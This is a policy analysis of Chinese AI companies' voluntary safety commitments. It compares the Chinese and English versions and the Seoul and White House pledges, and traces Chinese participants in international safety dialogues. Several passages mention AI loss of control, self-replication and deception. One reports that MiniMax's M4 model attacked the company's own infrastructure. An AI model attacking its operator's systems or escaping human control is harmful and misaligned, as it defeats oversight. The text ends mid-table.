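Foreigners should conclude more from a signal if sending it would cost an insincere company more than a sincere one. A used-car seller's praise for the car is a cheap signal that tells the buyer almost nothing, because the seller of a bad car would praise it too. An offer of a year's free repairs is a costly signal and more informative, because it costs the seller little if the car is sound and a great deal if it isn't. A grand launch is expensive but isn't good evidence of sincerity, because a company that means to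 ignore its promises can pay for one as easily as a company that means to keep them.

An AI company can easily promise to "enhance model transparency" even if it doesn't intend to change anything. Publishing a threshold at which it will stop, and letting outsiders run the tests, is harder because this would expose a company that meant to release the model anyway. Nearly everything in the December 2024 commitments is the easy kind of promise, with no thresholds, deadlines or penalties. Such promises can still be sincere, and they are useful when both sides want the same thing, such as knowing whom to call after an accident.

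### Society in Chinese, the international community in English

The clearest sign that someone had foreign readers in mind is a difference between CAICT's Chinese and English versions of the July 2025 commitments framework. In the Chinese preamble, self-discipline commitments are a key element in gaining the trust of society (社会信任), while in the English version they are a foundation for gaining "the trust of the international community".

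This could be a slip. The Chinese for "international community" is 国际社会, literally "international society", and a translator might have supplied the missing word without thinking. But the word for society, 社会, also occurs elsewhere in the framework, and there the translator did not make it international:

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Published English |
|---|---|---|
| 获得社会信任 | gain the trust of society | "gaining the trust of the international community" |
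| 接受社会各界监督 | accept supervision by all sectors of society | "subject to the oversight of all stakeholders" |
| 社会面临的挑战 | challenges that society faces | "pressing challenges faced by society" |
| 弥合智能鸿沟 | close the intelligence divide | "bridging the global intelligence divide" |

The last phrase describes unequal access to AI as "global" only in the English version, so the English refers to the world beyond China in two places where the Chinese does not.

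A Chinese reader would probably take "society" to mean the Chinese public and institutions, especially as the next sentence promises to accept their supervision. So CAICT told each group of readers that the companies wanted that group's trust. Both statements can be true, and many organisations adapt a text for its readers, but the difference suggests that CAICT considered foreigners a separate audience.

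The gap between the Chinese and English wording probably dates from December 2024. The English version of China AI Industry Alliance (2024) already has "the trust of the global community". The rest of the sentence follows the Chinese of July 2025 almost word for word, with "deeply understand" for 深知, where the 2025 English has the looser "fully recognize". The simplest explanation is that the Chinese stayed the same while someone polished the English. But this is inferred from the translations, and the 2024 Chinese could have had 国际社会 ("international community") and lost 国际 ("international") by July 2025.

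The preamble also uses the language of Chinese diplomacy. Its opening remark that AI has a profound influence on economic and social development and the progress of human civilisation comes almost verbatim from the Global AI Governance Initiative, as does its mention of "unpredictable" risks. The closing slogans about putting people first and using AI for good also come from the Initiative. But a think tank under a ministry has reasons to quote Xi's initiative even in a document that no foreigner will read.

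The first release was badly timed for a foreign audience. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the seventeen companies endorsed the commitments on 24 December 2024, when many Western officials and journalists would have been on holiday and the Paris summit was still seven weeks away. DeepSeek also appears as "DeepQuest" in the English list of signatories. If the alliance wrote that list itself, it did not take much care over how foreigners would receive it.

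### What CAICT changed in July 2025

The second release was much more international. CAICT's president presented the framework at a session of the World AI Conference whose participants included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists to warn about AI. It was the first time one of the conference's main forums or plenaries had focused explicitly on safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

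Concordia AI found the first five commitments unchanged. In the English version, "safety" became "security and safety" in the title and much of the text. The Chinese title kept *anquan*, which covers both meanings, so Chinese readers would not have noticed a difference. CAICT may have wanted a fuller translation, or may have been following foreign usage, since Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February.

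CAICT changed the substance of the sixth commitment. It cut the wording on bias, discrimination and uncontrollable agents, and added promises about misuse in "frontier fields" and "high-risk scenarios" without naming any field or scenario.

The addition fits the signalling account, because preventing misuse is a priority for Western governments. The deletion is harder to explain this way, since loss of control was among the main worries of the foreign scientists in the room, and a drafter who wanted to impress them would have kept the reference to uncontrollable agents. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, told the session that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear technology. CAICT left these specifics out of the sixth commitment, perhaps because naming a danger would have given outsiders something to check.

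The seventh commitment, which is new, is a promise to take part in global dialogues on AI safety and to share experience of identifying, assessing and controlling risks. It is easy to keep, since a company can do so by sending someone to a conference. The AIIA had already emphasized international engagement in its 2019 draft pledge, according to New America.

The second half of the commitment covers public education, skills training and the intelligence divide, which have less to do with Western safety institutes and are closer to what Chinese leaders offer developing countries. At the same conference, China held a ministerial meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations, which Concordia AI thought had focused mainly on the Global South. The American government, meanwhile, had become less interested in safety promises. President Trump had rescinded Biden's executive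 order on AI in January 2025, and Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". CAICT nevertheless expanded the pledge, whereas one would expect it to have lost interest if it had been writing mainly for the American government.

CAICT ended its Chinese announcement by saying that foreign colleagues at the conference, whom it did not name, had highly praised China's work in getting leading companies to make voluntary commitments. The technology site IT之家 ran the announcement four days later without that sentence. CAICT's remark suggests that foreign approval was also useful at home, where a think tank could show it to the ministry as proof of good work.

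### An institute built for foreign meetings

CnAISDA, under whose name CAICT released the 2025 framework, gives the signalling account stronger support than either version of the pledge. The association had eight founding members when it launched in Paris in February 2025, according to Concordia AI:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
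- three research institutes, namely the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two think tanks under the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development

Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international discussions. When they wrote in June 2025, it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Its website was only in English, though an organisation meant to supervise Chinese developers would need a Chinese one first. AI Frontiers found the same gaps in October.

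The government's role in CnAISDA was unclear at first. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who became its chief public voice, wrote that it had government support. The first official to confirm this was Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under the state planning commission. He did so in July, at the session where CAICT released the framework. Singer and colleagues thought the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and called it "a passport to important conversations" for the leadership.

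CnAISDA's name and founding text also differ between English and Chinese. The English name puts "safety" before "development", and the Chinese name reverses the order. In the English version of the text its founders shared in Paris, they propose to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. In the Chinese version, they propose only to give early warning (进行预警) of such systems. Both versions address extreme risk and mention red lines, but the Chinese one omits thresholds, which are central to Western frontier safety frameworks. AI Frontiers quoted the English phrase as evidence of what CnAISDA stood for, so the stronger wording reached the people most likely to care about it.

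CnAISDA had purposes besides publicity. Several of its leading figures had warned about catastrophic risk for years, and an institute that foreign counterparts could contact was useful to them even without a budget. In July 2026 it organised a private discussion of frontier AI and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). A closed meeting attracts little publicity, although the organisers later announced in English that it had been a success.

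The founders also had a domestic audience to think about. In the months before the launch, groups in Beijing and Shanghai had competed to become China's safety institute, and some had put up websites as if they already had the role. Chinese state media then covered the Paris event extensively. But CnAISDA did not exist publicly when the companies signed in December 2024, so its foreign focus is evidence about the July 2025 framework but only indirect evidence about the original pledge.

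### Two more Chinese names on the Seoul list

On Friday 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the UK and Republic of Korea governments added four companies to their list of Seoul signatories: the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI and the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). With Zhipu, there were now three Chinese signatories, all of which had also signed the December 2024 commitments.

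Signing a foreign pledge three days before a summit is what the signalling account predicts. The pledge was fairly demanding on paper, because it committed both companies to the Seoul thresholds and its deadline left them only a weekend to publish a safety framework. But a promise like this constrains a company only if someone holds the company to it, and AI Frontiers found in October that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled theirs.

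The other fourteen companies are harder to interpret, because their signatures alone don't show whether they wanted foreign approval. They signed only the Chinese pledge, which suggests they had another audience in mind, since a company that mainly wanted foreign approval could have signed the Seoul text. Foreign officials already knew that text, and the British government maintained the list of its signatories. But a company that wanted foreign approval while committing to as little as possible would also have signed only the Chinese pledge, because it has no thresholds.

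### State media in 2026

By 2026 the Chinese state was presenting AI safety to foreigners as a national contribution. Science and Technology Daily's *China Contributes to Global AI Governance* (2026), published in English after that year's World AI Conference, says that the world is short of governance and that China is "committed to working with all parties" to improve it. Thome's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) describes the conference as a whole as a pitch for Chinese leadership.

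In December the Global Times, a state newspaper that also publishes in English, applied this message to the companies. In *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, Ma (2026) reported that DeepSeek had issued its risk policy and that MiniMax had kept some capabilities of its new M4 model out of the public version. An academic told Ma that the trend showed the "transparency and responsibility of Chinese companies". Ma then turned to people who "hype so-called safety risks" of open models, especially Chinese ones, and to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that the American industry should not pause unless China did too.

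Holding back capabilities is a stronger signal than anything in the pledge because a company loses users by doing it, but it is also good advertising. MiniMax told customers how powerful M4 was when it explained that the model could break published cryptographic schemes and had attacked the company's own infrastructure.

The academic also said that tighter releases were "not an abandonment of open sourcing". Xi had reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI at the conference in July, a statement that Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China called notable in DigiChina's *Forum*. The newspaper therefore had to present the companies as both cautious and open.

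Ma's article is good evidence of how the state uses corporate caution once it exists, but much weaker evidence of why the companies made promises two years earlier. Ma does not mention the December 2024 commitments. If their main purpose had been to reassure foreigners, an English-language defence of Chinese companies' safety record would have been an obvious place to cite them.

### Regulators, customers and investors

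Foreigners were not the only people whose opinion mattered to the signatories. One way to compare the possible audiences is to ask what each would reward and whether the companies offered it:

| Audience | What it would reward | What the commitments offer |
|---|---|---|
| Western governments and safety institutes | Thresholds, tests for weapons and hacking, outside checks | Red-teaming and, from 2025, unspecified work against misuse |
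| Developing countries | Access to AI, training, a voice in governance | Skills training and work on the intelligence divide, from 2025 |
| Chinese regulators | Discipline, named people in charge, support for official aims | Self-regulation, safety leads, incident response, Party phrases |
| Business customers | Reliable answers and protection for their data | Tests in finance, healthcare and law, encryption, access controls |
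| Investors | Few accidents and few surprises from regulators | Nothing aimed at them in particular |

The commitments address many of the concerns of business customers. In the second commitment, the companies promise to give priority to testing large models in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A foreign safety institute would be more interested in biological weapons, but the list makes sense to a Chinese bank or hospital that is deciding whether to buy a model. The third commitment protects business secrets and the files that users upload, which a corporate buyer would also ask about first. CAICT had the same customers in mind in its January 2026 blue book, which devotes a chapter to finance, healthcare, transport, energy and telecommunications.

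Chinese regulators had more power over the signatories than any foreigner did, and the industry ministry backed the pledge. The blue book, which CAICT wrote in Chinese for Chinese industry, presents the commitments as an example of companies reaching a consensus on self-discipline, without mentioning earning the world's trust. The case that the pledge was aimed at investors is mostly guesswork. They would presumably welcome a company on good terms with its regulator, but neither version of the pledge addresses them.

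CAICT's actions after the signing also point to a domestic purpose. It asked the companies to send details of their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025, so that it could compile good practices for the industry. A pledge meant only for foreigners would not have needed this. According to Concordia AI, CAICT also referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in the request when it encouraged the signatories to share their methods for evaluating risk. Because it was writing to Chinese companies about their internal work, its interest in the Western frameworks was not just meant to impress foreigners.

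## What a clause-by-clause comparison shows

Singer compared the two pledges theme by theme. A finer comparison divides the six December 2024 commitments into eighteen separate promises and looks for each one in three sources. The two Western sources are the Seoul commitments, as the UK and Republic of Korea governments published them, and the voluntary promises that the White House obtained from American AI companies in July 2023. The third source is Chinese regulation as it stood in December 2024, mainly the filing tests for chatbots and the 2017 Cybersecurity Law. That law already required companies that run networks to put someone in charge of security, monitor their systems, encrypt important data and prepare for emergencies.

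An element counts as close to a Western text only if its wording is similar, not just its subject. "Only here" means that none of the three contains the element, though most of these elements have precedents elsewhere, for example in CAICT's 2020 security framework.

| No. | The companies promise | Seoul commitments | White House, July 2023 | Chinese rules in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
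| I | Safety teams and a named leader | "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" | "trust and safety teams" | A person in charge of network security | Common to all |
| I | Safety risk baselines | Thresholds for intolerable risk | None | Pass marks in filing tests | Only here |
| I | Safety measures for open-source releases | None | None | None for the release itself | Only here |
| I | Risk management over the whole life cycle | Risk assessment "across the AI lifecycle" | None | Tests before launch and after important updates | Close to Seoul |
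| II | Red-teaming before release or update | "internal and external red-teaming" | The same words | Tests with a question bank | Close to both |
| II | Tests in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law | None | None | Accuracy in a few services, such as medical information | Only here |
| III | Detection of data poisoning | None | None | Content checks that would miss most of it | Only here |
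| III | Encryption and access control for business data | Security for model weights only | Security for model weights only | Encryption of important data | Already required |
| III | No leaks of secrets or private data by models | None | Research on privacy | Trade secrets and privacy among the 31 risks | Already required |
| IV | Monitoring and incident response | None | None | Monitoring and emergency plans | Already required |
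| IV | Regular penetration tests | Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | No general duty | Only here |
| V | Disclosure of safety measures | "public transparency on the implementation" | Disclosure of "red-teaming and safety procedures" | A report to the regulator | Close to White House |
| V | Disclosure of capabilities, fields of use and limits | "capabilities, limitations, and domains" of use | The same words | Suitable uses and limits | Close to both |
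| V | Risks stated in documents such as service agreements | No document named | Published reports | Limits, with service agreements as one place for them | Already required |
| VI | Research on bias and discrimination | "research on societal risks" | Research on "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination" | Tests for nine kinds of discrimination | Close to White House |
| VI | Research on uncontrollable agents and robots | None | Red-teaming of tool use | A general warning about loss of control | Only here |
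| VI | Publication of research findings | None | None | None | Only here |
| VI | AI that helps with society's challenges | "the world's greatest challenges" | "society's greatest challenges" | None | Close to both |

By this count, six elements are closest to a Western text, four were already required in China, one is common to all and seven appear only in the Chinese pledge. These numbers depend on how one divides the clauses and on comparing them by wording. If subject alone counted, testing and disclosure would also be common to all. The location of the matches within the Western texts is more useful than the totals.

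### The closest matches

The Chinese and Seoul commitments are closest in wording on disclosure. Chinese companies promise "clear information about the model's capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". In Seoul, companies promised to report publicly on "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Both cover the same three things, although the Chinese companies don't promise to name inappropriate uses. A translator could easily render "domains of appropriate use" as 适用领域, the Chinese for "applicable fields". But the match is weaker evidence of borrowing because TC260 had already recommended disclosing much the same three things in September 2024.

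The Chinese and Western commitments on red-teaming share only the term, and the work they describe differs. CnAISDA's Chinese version of July 2025 uses 红队测试, literally "red-team testing", so the term probably did not come from whoever wrote the English. Companies that signed the American promises agreed to red-team for biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, self-replication and the control of physical systems. The Seoul signatories promised to red-team for "severe and novel threats". The China AI Industry Alliance names no threat, and its next sentence gives priority to testing how well large models understand, reason and make decisions in ordinary sectors of the economy. Of the Seoul and Chinese pledges, only Seoul's mentions severe threats, although Singer writes that companies in both promise red-teaming "to identify severe threats".

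Chinese companies promise to test models before any release or update, while the American promise covers only "major public releases". The Chinese filing rules already required new tests after important updates, so this clause seems to combine a foreign method with a domestic schedule.

The third match comes at the end of the pledge, where the companies promise AI that contributes to "addressing the most pressing challenges faced by society". The last of the White House's eight commitments is to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems to help address society's greatest challenges". The Chinese wording of July 2025 has the same structure, with companies committing to develop and deploy AI systems to help address the challenges that society faces. It has no word for "pressing", which the translator added. CAICT rewrote this commitment in 2025, so the Chinese wording of December 2024 may have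 been slightly different.

This last match is probably the best evidence of the three, because making AI safe does not require a promise to work on society's other problems. A drafter concerned with accidents and misuse would think of testing and warning users, but she would be less likely to end with that promise unless she had seen another pledge that did. But "AI for good" is a common slogan in China, and a Chinese drafter might have ended with it out of habit.

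### A list that began in Washington

All three phrases are in the list of current best practices that opens the Seoul text, before the numbered outcomes. British and Korean officials based that list on the White House's eight commitments, which cover the same eight subjects in the same order. In places they left the wording almost unchanged. Both texts include "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", for example. Elsewhere they mostly shortened the American wording.

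So wherever the Chinese pledge resembles Seoul's opening list, it also resembles the White House text, which was ten months older than Seoul's. CAICT knew the White House text too, and in its December 2024 risk report it counted sixteen companies that had signed it by November, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Apple.

The Chinese pledge shows no copying as close as that between the White House and Seoul texts. Its English version shares hardly any phrases longer than three words with the Seoul text. No sentence in it is borrowed as directly as the one on weapons, with four verbs in a row, that TC260 took from President Biden's executive order. Singer's description, "sometimes identical language", is fair for terms such as red-teaming but not for whole clauses.

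The order of the promises is better evidence of borrowing than their wording. The Chinese pledge and the American list share five broad subjects in the same order: red-teaming, security, disclosure of capabilities, research on risks, and society's challenges. Five subjects can be arranged in 120 orders, but that figure exaggerates the strength of the evidence, since many drafters would naturally put testing near the start and research near the end.

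CAICT also had its own scheme for Commitments I to IV. Its December risk report advises companies to set up a risk team under a senior leader, and divides technical risks among data, models, software and infrastructure. The four commitments cover the same topics in a different order.

The last two commitments fit the White House list better than they fit CAICT's scheme. Commitment V corresponds to the list's sixth item, on disclosure, and commitment VI to its seventh and eighth, on research and on society's challenges. The December 2024 text is very like what CAICT's staff would have produced if they had written the first four commitments largely from their own material and then used a Western list for the rest. This is only a reconstruction, but it explains why the first four resemble the Seoul commitments so much less than the last two do.

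### White House or Seoul

Where the two Western texts differ, the Chinese wording might show which one CAICT used.

| Detail | White House | Seoul | December 2024 commitments | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose challenges AI should help with | Society's | The world's | Society's | White House |
| Bias and discrimination as research subjects | Named | Not named | Named | White House |
| Risk across the life cycle | Not mentioned | In the first numbered promise | In commitment I | Seoul |
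| Internal organisation | A passing mention of teams | A separate outcome on accountability | The first commitment | Seoul |

None of these details is conclusive. "Society" is so common in Chinese official prose that a drafter could have used it without an American source. The filing tests already covered discrimination, and CAICT had taken the idea of an AI life cycle from ISO in 2020. A drafter could have produced this mixture with both Western texts open, or after reading only a Chinese summary of them, such as the one in CAICT's risk report.

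The comparison therefore makes it fairly likely that CAICT's drafters knew the eight-item list, but it can't show where they got it. CAICT may have taken the idea of a joint pledge from Seoul and some of the contents from Washington. The White House commitments contain no thresholds and no promise to stop, so if the drafters worked from them, the omission of both from CAICT's pledge wouldn't mean that anyone had removed them.

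Translation also limits the method. CAICT presumably wrote the pledge in Chinese, and the translator may have chosen phrases familiar from Western documents. In the English version of the second commitment, for instance, companies test models in "critical domains", but the 2025 Chinese version uses 场景 ("settings") with no adjective.

### What only the Chinese companies promised

Two of the six commitments cover data and infrastructure security. In the Western texts, companies promise mainly to guard their own unreleased model weights. The Chinese companies promise to protect their customers' secrets and files and to keep attackers out of the systems that run their models. They do not mention weights, although CAICT's risk report warns that attackers may steal them and recommends encryption.

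These clauses could have a foreign source other than Seoul or Washington. *安全AI系统开发指南* (2024) is a Chinese edition of a guide to secure AI development that the British and American cybersecurity agencies, NCSC and CISA, published with partners from sixteen other countries. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contributed to it. CAICT's risk report also mentions an American study of attacks on machine learning, including data poisoning, that NIST published in January 2024. But CAICT had already discussed poisoned data, encryption and isolated environments in 2020, so it didn't need either document as a source for these ideas.

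The promise to protect files that users upload is specific enough that it could have come from the companies' own products. Businesses often connect the chatbots they buy to their internal documents, and a badly designed system may then reveal one employee's files to another. In its January 2026 blue book, CAICT describes its own question-answering system, which answers only from documents the user has permission to see.

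The list of sectors for testing also looks domestic. Near the start of its December risk report, CAICT credits AI with improvements in industry, healthcare, education, transport, finance and culture. The pledge lists four of these six as sectors for testing and adds law. Its opening sentence also describes technology as releasing "dividends" (价值红利), an expression CAICT uses habitually, including in the prefaces of the risk report and the blue book. Although CAICT may have borrowed parts of the pledge, it wrote much of the text in its own voice.

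Sector tests reassure customers and also address a real kind of harm. A model that misreads a drug dose can injure a patient without having any dangerous capability. But such tests would not show whether the same model could help someone make a weapon, which the White House wanted red teams to find out.

The Chinese companies promise to take "appropriate safety measures" when they open-source a model. Their business in open models can't fully explain this clause, because Meta and Mistral also publish open models and the Seoul text they signed has no such clause. In its risk report, CAICT argues that governments can hardly enforce rules for open-source models once the models circulate worldwide, which is one reason it wants industry bodies to do more. An industry pledge was an obvious way to put this into practice, although each company can decide which measures are "appropriate".

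The Chinese pledge also applies to more models than either Western text. The American promises of July 2023 cover only generative models more powerful than any that companies had released by then. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, a version from September 2023, covers models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The Seoul commitments cover frontier AI. The Chinese companies set no such limit, so Megvii, for instance, promised to red-team its computer-vision models even if they were far from the frontier. Because the pledge covered so many models, the drafters had to choose measures that almost any AI company could adopt.

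### Safety risk baselines

In the first commitment, the companies promise to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines", which might correspond to the Seoul thresholds. The Chinese term for "safety risk baselines" is 安全风险基线, and the wording for "realistic" is 符合实际需求 ("that meet actual needs").

The phrase is not a translation of "thresholds", which CAICT rendered as 阈值 when it described the Seoul commitments in its December 2024 report. The same report used "risk baseline" (风险基线) for a set of testing tools from Singapore that developers can use to check a model against a reference standard. The blue book mostly distinguishes the two terms. It refers to models' capability thresholds (能力阈值) for severe risks, and uses "safety baseline" (安全基线) for the minimum requirements that a company sets at the design stage.

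The distinction matters in practice. Suppose a company sets a baseline, or minimum level of protection, that requires its models to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests. A model that refuses 93% fails, so the company trains it further until it passes.

A threshold in the Seoul sense is a maximum level of risk. A company might decide, for example, not to accept a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Training the model to refuse such requests may not be enough, because the model still has the ability and someone may find a way around the refusals. If the company can't reduce the risk by other means, it has to stop.

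Baselines and thresholds can overlap. In one passage of the blue book, CAICT uses "safety baseline requirements" (安全基线要求) in describing OpenAI's rule that only models of medium risk or lower may be deployed. (CAICT attributes the rule to the second version of OpenAI's framework, but it comes from the first.) Such a baseline would function as a threshold, and a Chinese company could read the pledge this way and set a firm limit.

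In Seoul, companies promised to explain how they chose their thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and take advice from trusted outsiders. Signatories to the Chinese commitments promise none of this, and they don't say what will happen if a model fails to meet a baseline. A company that sets its baselines according to its "actual needs" could set them at a level its current models already meet.

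The word "baseline" doesn't show whether CAICT worked from the Seoul text. If it did, the baseline is probably a reduced form of Seoul's thresholds, since both appear next to the promise to manage risk over the life cycle. Otherwise, CAICT more likely took the word from cybersecurity, where a baseline is a system's minimum secure configuration.

### The missing thresholds

In the December 2024 commitments, the companies do not name any level of risk as intolerable or promise to stop developing or releasing a model. Many readers considered these the most important parts of the Seoul text. The UK government put the promise not to develop or deploy dangerous models near the top of its announcement. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, sums up the agreement as a promise to "make responsible scaling policies". By that standard, the Chinese companies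 adopted most of Seoul's preliminary commitments but not its central one.

The Chinese commitments also leave out evaluation by outsiders. The Seoul signatories promised external red-teaming and agreed to consider results from independent evaluators and governments where appropriate. The Chinese companies promise to use "dedicated simulation and red-teaming experts", who could all be their own staff. Regulators already tested public chatbots before launch and CAICT ran a safety benchmark, which makes the omission less serious. In its risk report, CAICT also advises companies to bring in outside testers.

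The companies also make no promise to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and this gap is harder to explain. Both Western lists contain that promise, and Chinese rules had required labels on synthetic media since January 2023, so it would have been one of the easiest to include whether CAICT was adapting a foreign pledge or restating domestic law. The companies did promise encryption, which the law also required, so overlap with the law does not explain which promises were included.

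Singer gives an economic explanation for the missing red lines. China wants AI to raise growth, and Singer says its government was anxious not to appear to be overregulating, because its crackdown on technology companies during the COVID years had lasting effects. A promise to stop at a certain capability would have given that impression. This explanation is plausible, and it would apply whichever Western text CAICT was working from.

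CAICT's own advice complicates the explanation, though. In the risk report, published the same month as the pledge, CAICT tells companies to consider delaying or cancelling (推迟或取消) the deployment of an AI system if a high-priority risk would seriously affect a particular use and they can't reduce it soon. It also tells them to compare the risk that remains after safeguards with the level they have decided to accept, to judge whether the system is ready for that use. This is close to the Seoul promise to go ahead only if "residual risks would stay below the thresholds". So an institute under the industry ministry could publicly recommend stopping a deployment, and apparently did not think this would alarm anyone.

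A defender of Singer's explanation can reply that this advice is much narrower than the Seoul promise because it concerns one application at a time. A company that follows it might withdraw a medical chatbot while continuing to train the model behind it, which would do little harm to the economy. It is also only advice, and nobody signed it. On this view, CAICT objected only to a public promise that could interrupt the development of a company's best model, not to stopping in general.

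The absence of official criteria could be just as important. In Seoul, companies agreed to set thresholds with input from their home governments where appropriate. In December 2024 the Chinese government had little input to offer, because TC260's framework called for grading risks without saying in detail how. The red lines CAICT mentions in describing its benchmark concern prohibited content, which is a matter for regulators. A Chinese company that announced its own limit for catastrophic risk would have been setting one that it might expect the state to set, and officials might later have chosen a different limit. If this was the obstacle, Chinese companies should become more willing to publish thresholds once official documents contain criteria. If Singer's account is right, they will remain reluctant for as long as growth has priority.

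The range of signatories may have contributed to the lack of capability thresholds. A telecoms operator or a maker of speech-recognition software has little reason to work out when a model's abilities in biology become dangerous. But a threshold places almost no burden on a company that will never reach it, so these signatories would not have had a strong reason to object to one.

At least one of the seventeen, Zhipu, had no objection in principle, since it had already signed the Seoul text. The omission therefore does not show that every Chinese developer would have refused. Other companies or an official may have asked CAICT to remove the thresholds, or nobody may have proposed them. The final wording would be the same in each case, so only drafts or the people involved could show what happened.

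## The people and institutions that carried ideas between China and the West

The people who took part in both Chinese and Western discussions of AI safety are easier to trace than the pledge's drafters, because they signed joint statements, gave speeches and advised governments.

A person who carries ideas between China and the West can argue with an official, answer objections and explain why a foreign worry matters in Beijing. Ideas can also cross the border without go-betweens. For example, TC260 almost certainly took a sentence from an American executive order.

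### Concordia AI

Brian Tse, who founded and runs Concordia AI, has long-standing ties to Western AI organisations. A former J.P. Morgan banker, he advised the Partnership on AI and is affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025). He also wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles, and presented research at DeepMind, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*.

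Concordia AI, a social enterprise, wrote a risk framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, holds a safety forum at the World AI Conference and tests models on its own Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August several models had crossed what it called a key threshold.

Concordia was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited to the Seoul summit. In the ministers' session, Tse called for international red lines, tests to warn when a model was approaching one, and responses "that can be triggered if certain risk thresholds are crossed" (Concordia AI published his remarks). His proposal follows the responsible-scaling template but applies it to countries instead of companies.

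The head of a Beijing organisation asked for thresholds seven months before CAICT issued a pledge without any. In a note to the speech, Concordia cited CAICT's safety benchmark as an example of Chinese testing. Concordia was therefore following CAICT's work, but the citation doesn't show that CAICT's drafters were following Concordia's.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Tse took some of his red lines from the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in Beijing two months earlier. The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, started the series in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, which hosts the dialogues, began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

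Each meeting produces a joint statement. The signatories of the first four appear in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, and some came from Chinese AI companies or CAICT:

| Meeting | What the signatories called for | Signatories from Chinese AI companies and CAICT |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and governance | None |
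| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines | Zhipu's chief executive, ByteDance's head of research, RealAI's chief executive |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification | Zhipu's chief scientist |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety tests, verifiable red lines, systems designed to be safe | CAICT's Wei Kai and Hu Naying, a co-founder of Stepfun, RealAI's chief executive |

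On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". At least three of the seventeen companies that signed in December therefore had a senior person who had signed or heard the red lines nine months earlier. In ByteDance's case, that person came from the parent group.

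Zhipu has the fullest record of signatures. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and the company signed the Seoul commitments in May, which Zhang highlighted at a conference in June. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice in September. Zhipu's leaders were evidently comfortable with red lines before Seoul, which may be why it was the first Chinese company to sign there. But an executive's signature is a poor guide to what the company will promise. ByteDance's head of research had signed on to the same red lines, yet ByteDance did not join the Seoul commitments in May 2024 or in February 2025, when two more Chinese companies did.

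CAICT's link to the dialogues came later. Wei, who directs its AI institute and chairs the AIIA's general working group, first appears as a signatory in July 2025, seven months after the original pledge. He or his colleagues could have attended the earlier meeting with officials, since the organisers named few attendees.

### Four advisers

Singer and colleagues write that academics are often the main route by which policy ideas reach the government in China. They profile four people who connected foreign discussions of catastrophic risk with Chinese institutions.

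Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, his field's highest honour, and Xi has praised him in a public letter. He told the World AI Conference in July 2024 that people had found a way to "create a new species" and would be eliminated if they did nothing. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council. In May 2024 he and Yao helped write an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control.

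Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, leads a Tsinghua centre that has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. The centre and the Brookings Institution produced parallel glossaries of AI terms, which are useful because the Chinese word for "safety" also means "security". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has warned the UN Security Council about the risk of human extinction from AI and sits on a national committee on AI governance.

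At least two of the Chinese participants, Fu and Xue, were calling for controllable AI before the dialogues began. Fu led work on a set of principles in 2019 that included controllability. Xue chaired the body that published ethical norms for the science ministry in 2021, and those norms included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Foreign colleagues at the meetings may therefore have sharpened their views rather than supplied them.

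### Following loss of control from text to text

Loss of control is a good idea to trace because it appears in joint statements, state documents and the pledge itself.

| Date | Source | Wording or substance |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ethical norms for the science ministry | AI "always under human control" |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | AI that "always remains under human control" |
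| 31 October 2023 | Oxford statement | AI "may escape human control altogether" |
| January 2024 | Premier Li Qiang at Davos | Human control is a red line |
| February 2024 | TC260-003 | Caution about AI that may deceive people, copy itself or modify itself |
| March 2024 | Beijing statement | No copying or self-improvement without human approval, and no undue pursuit of power |
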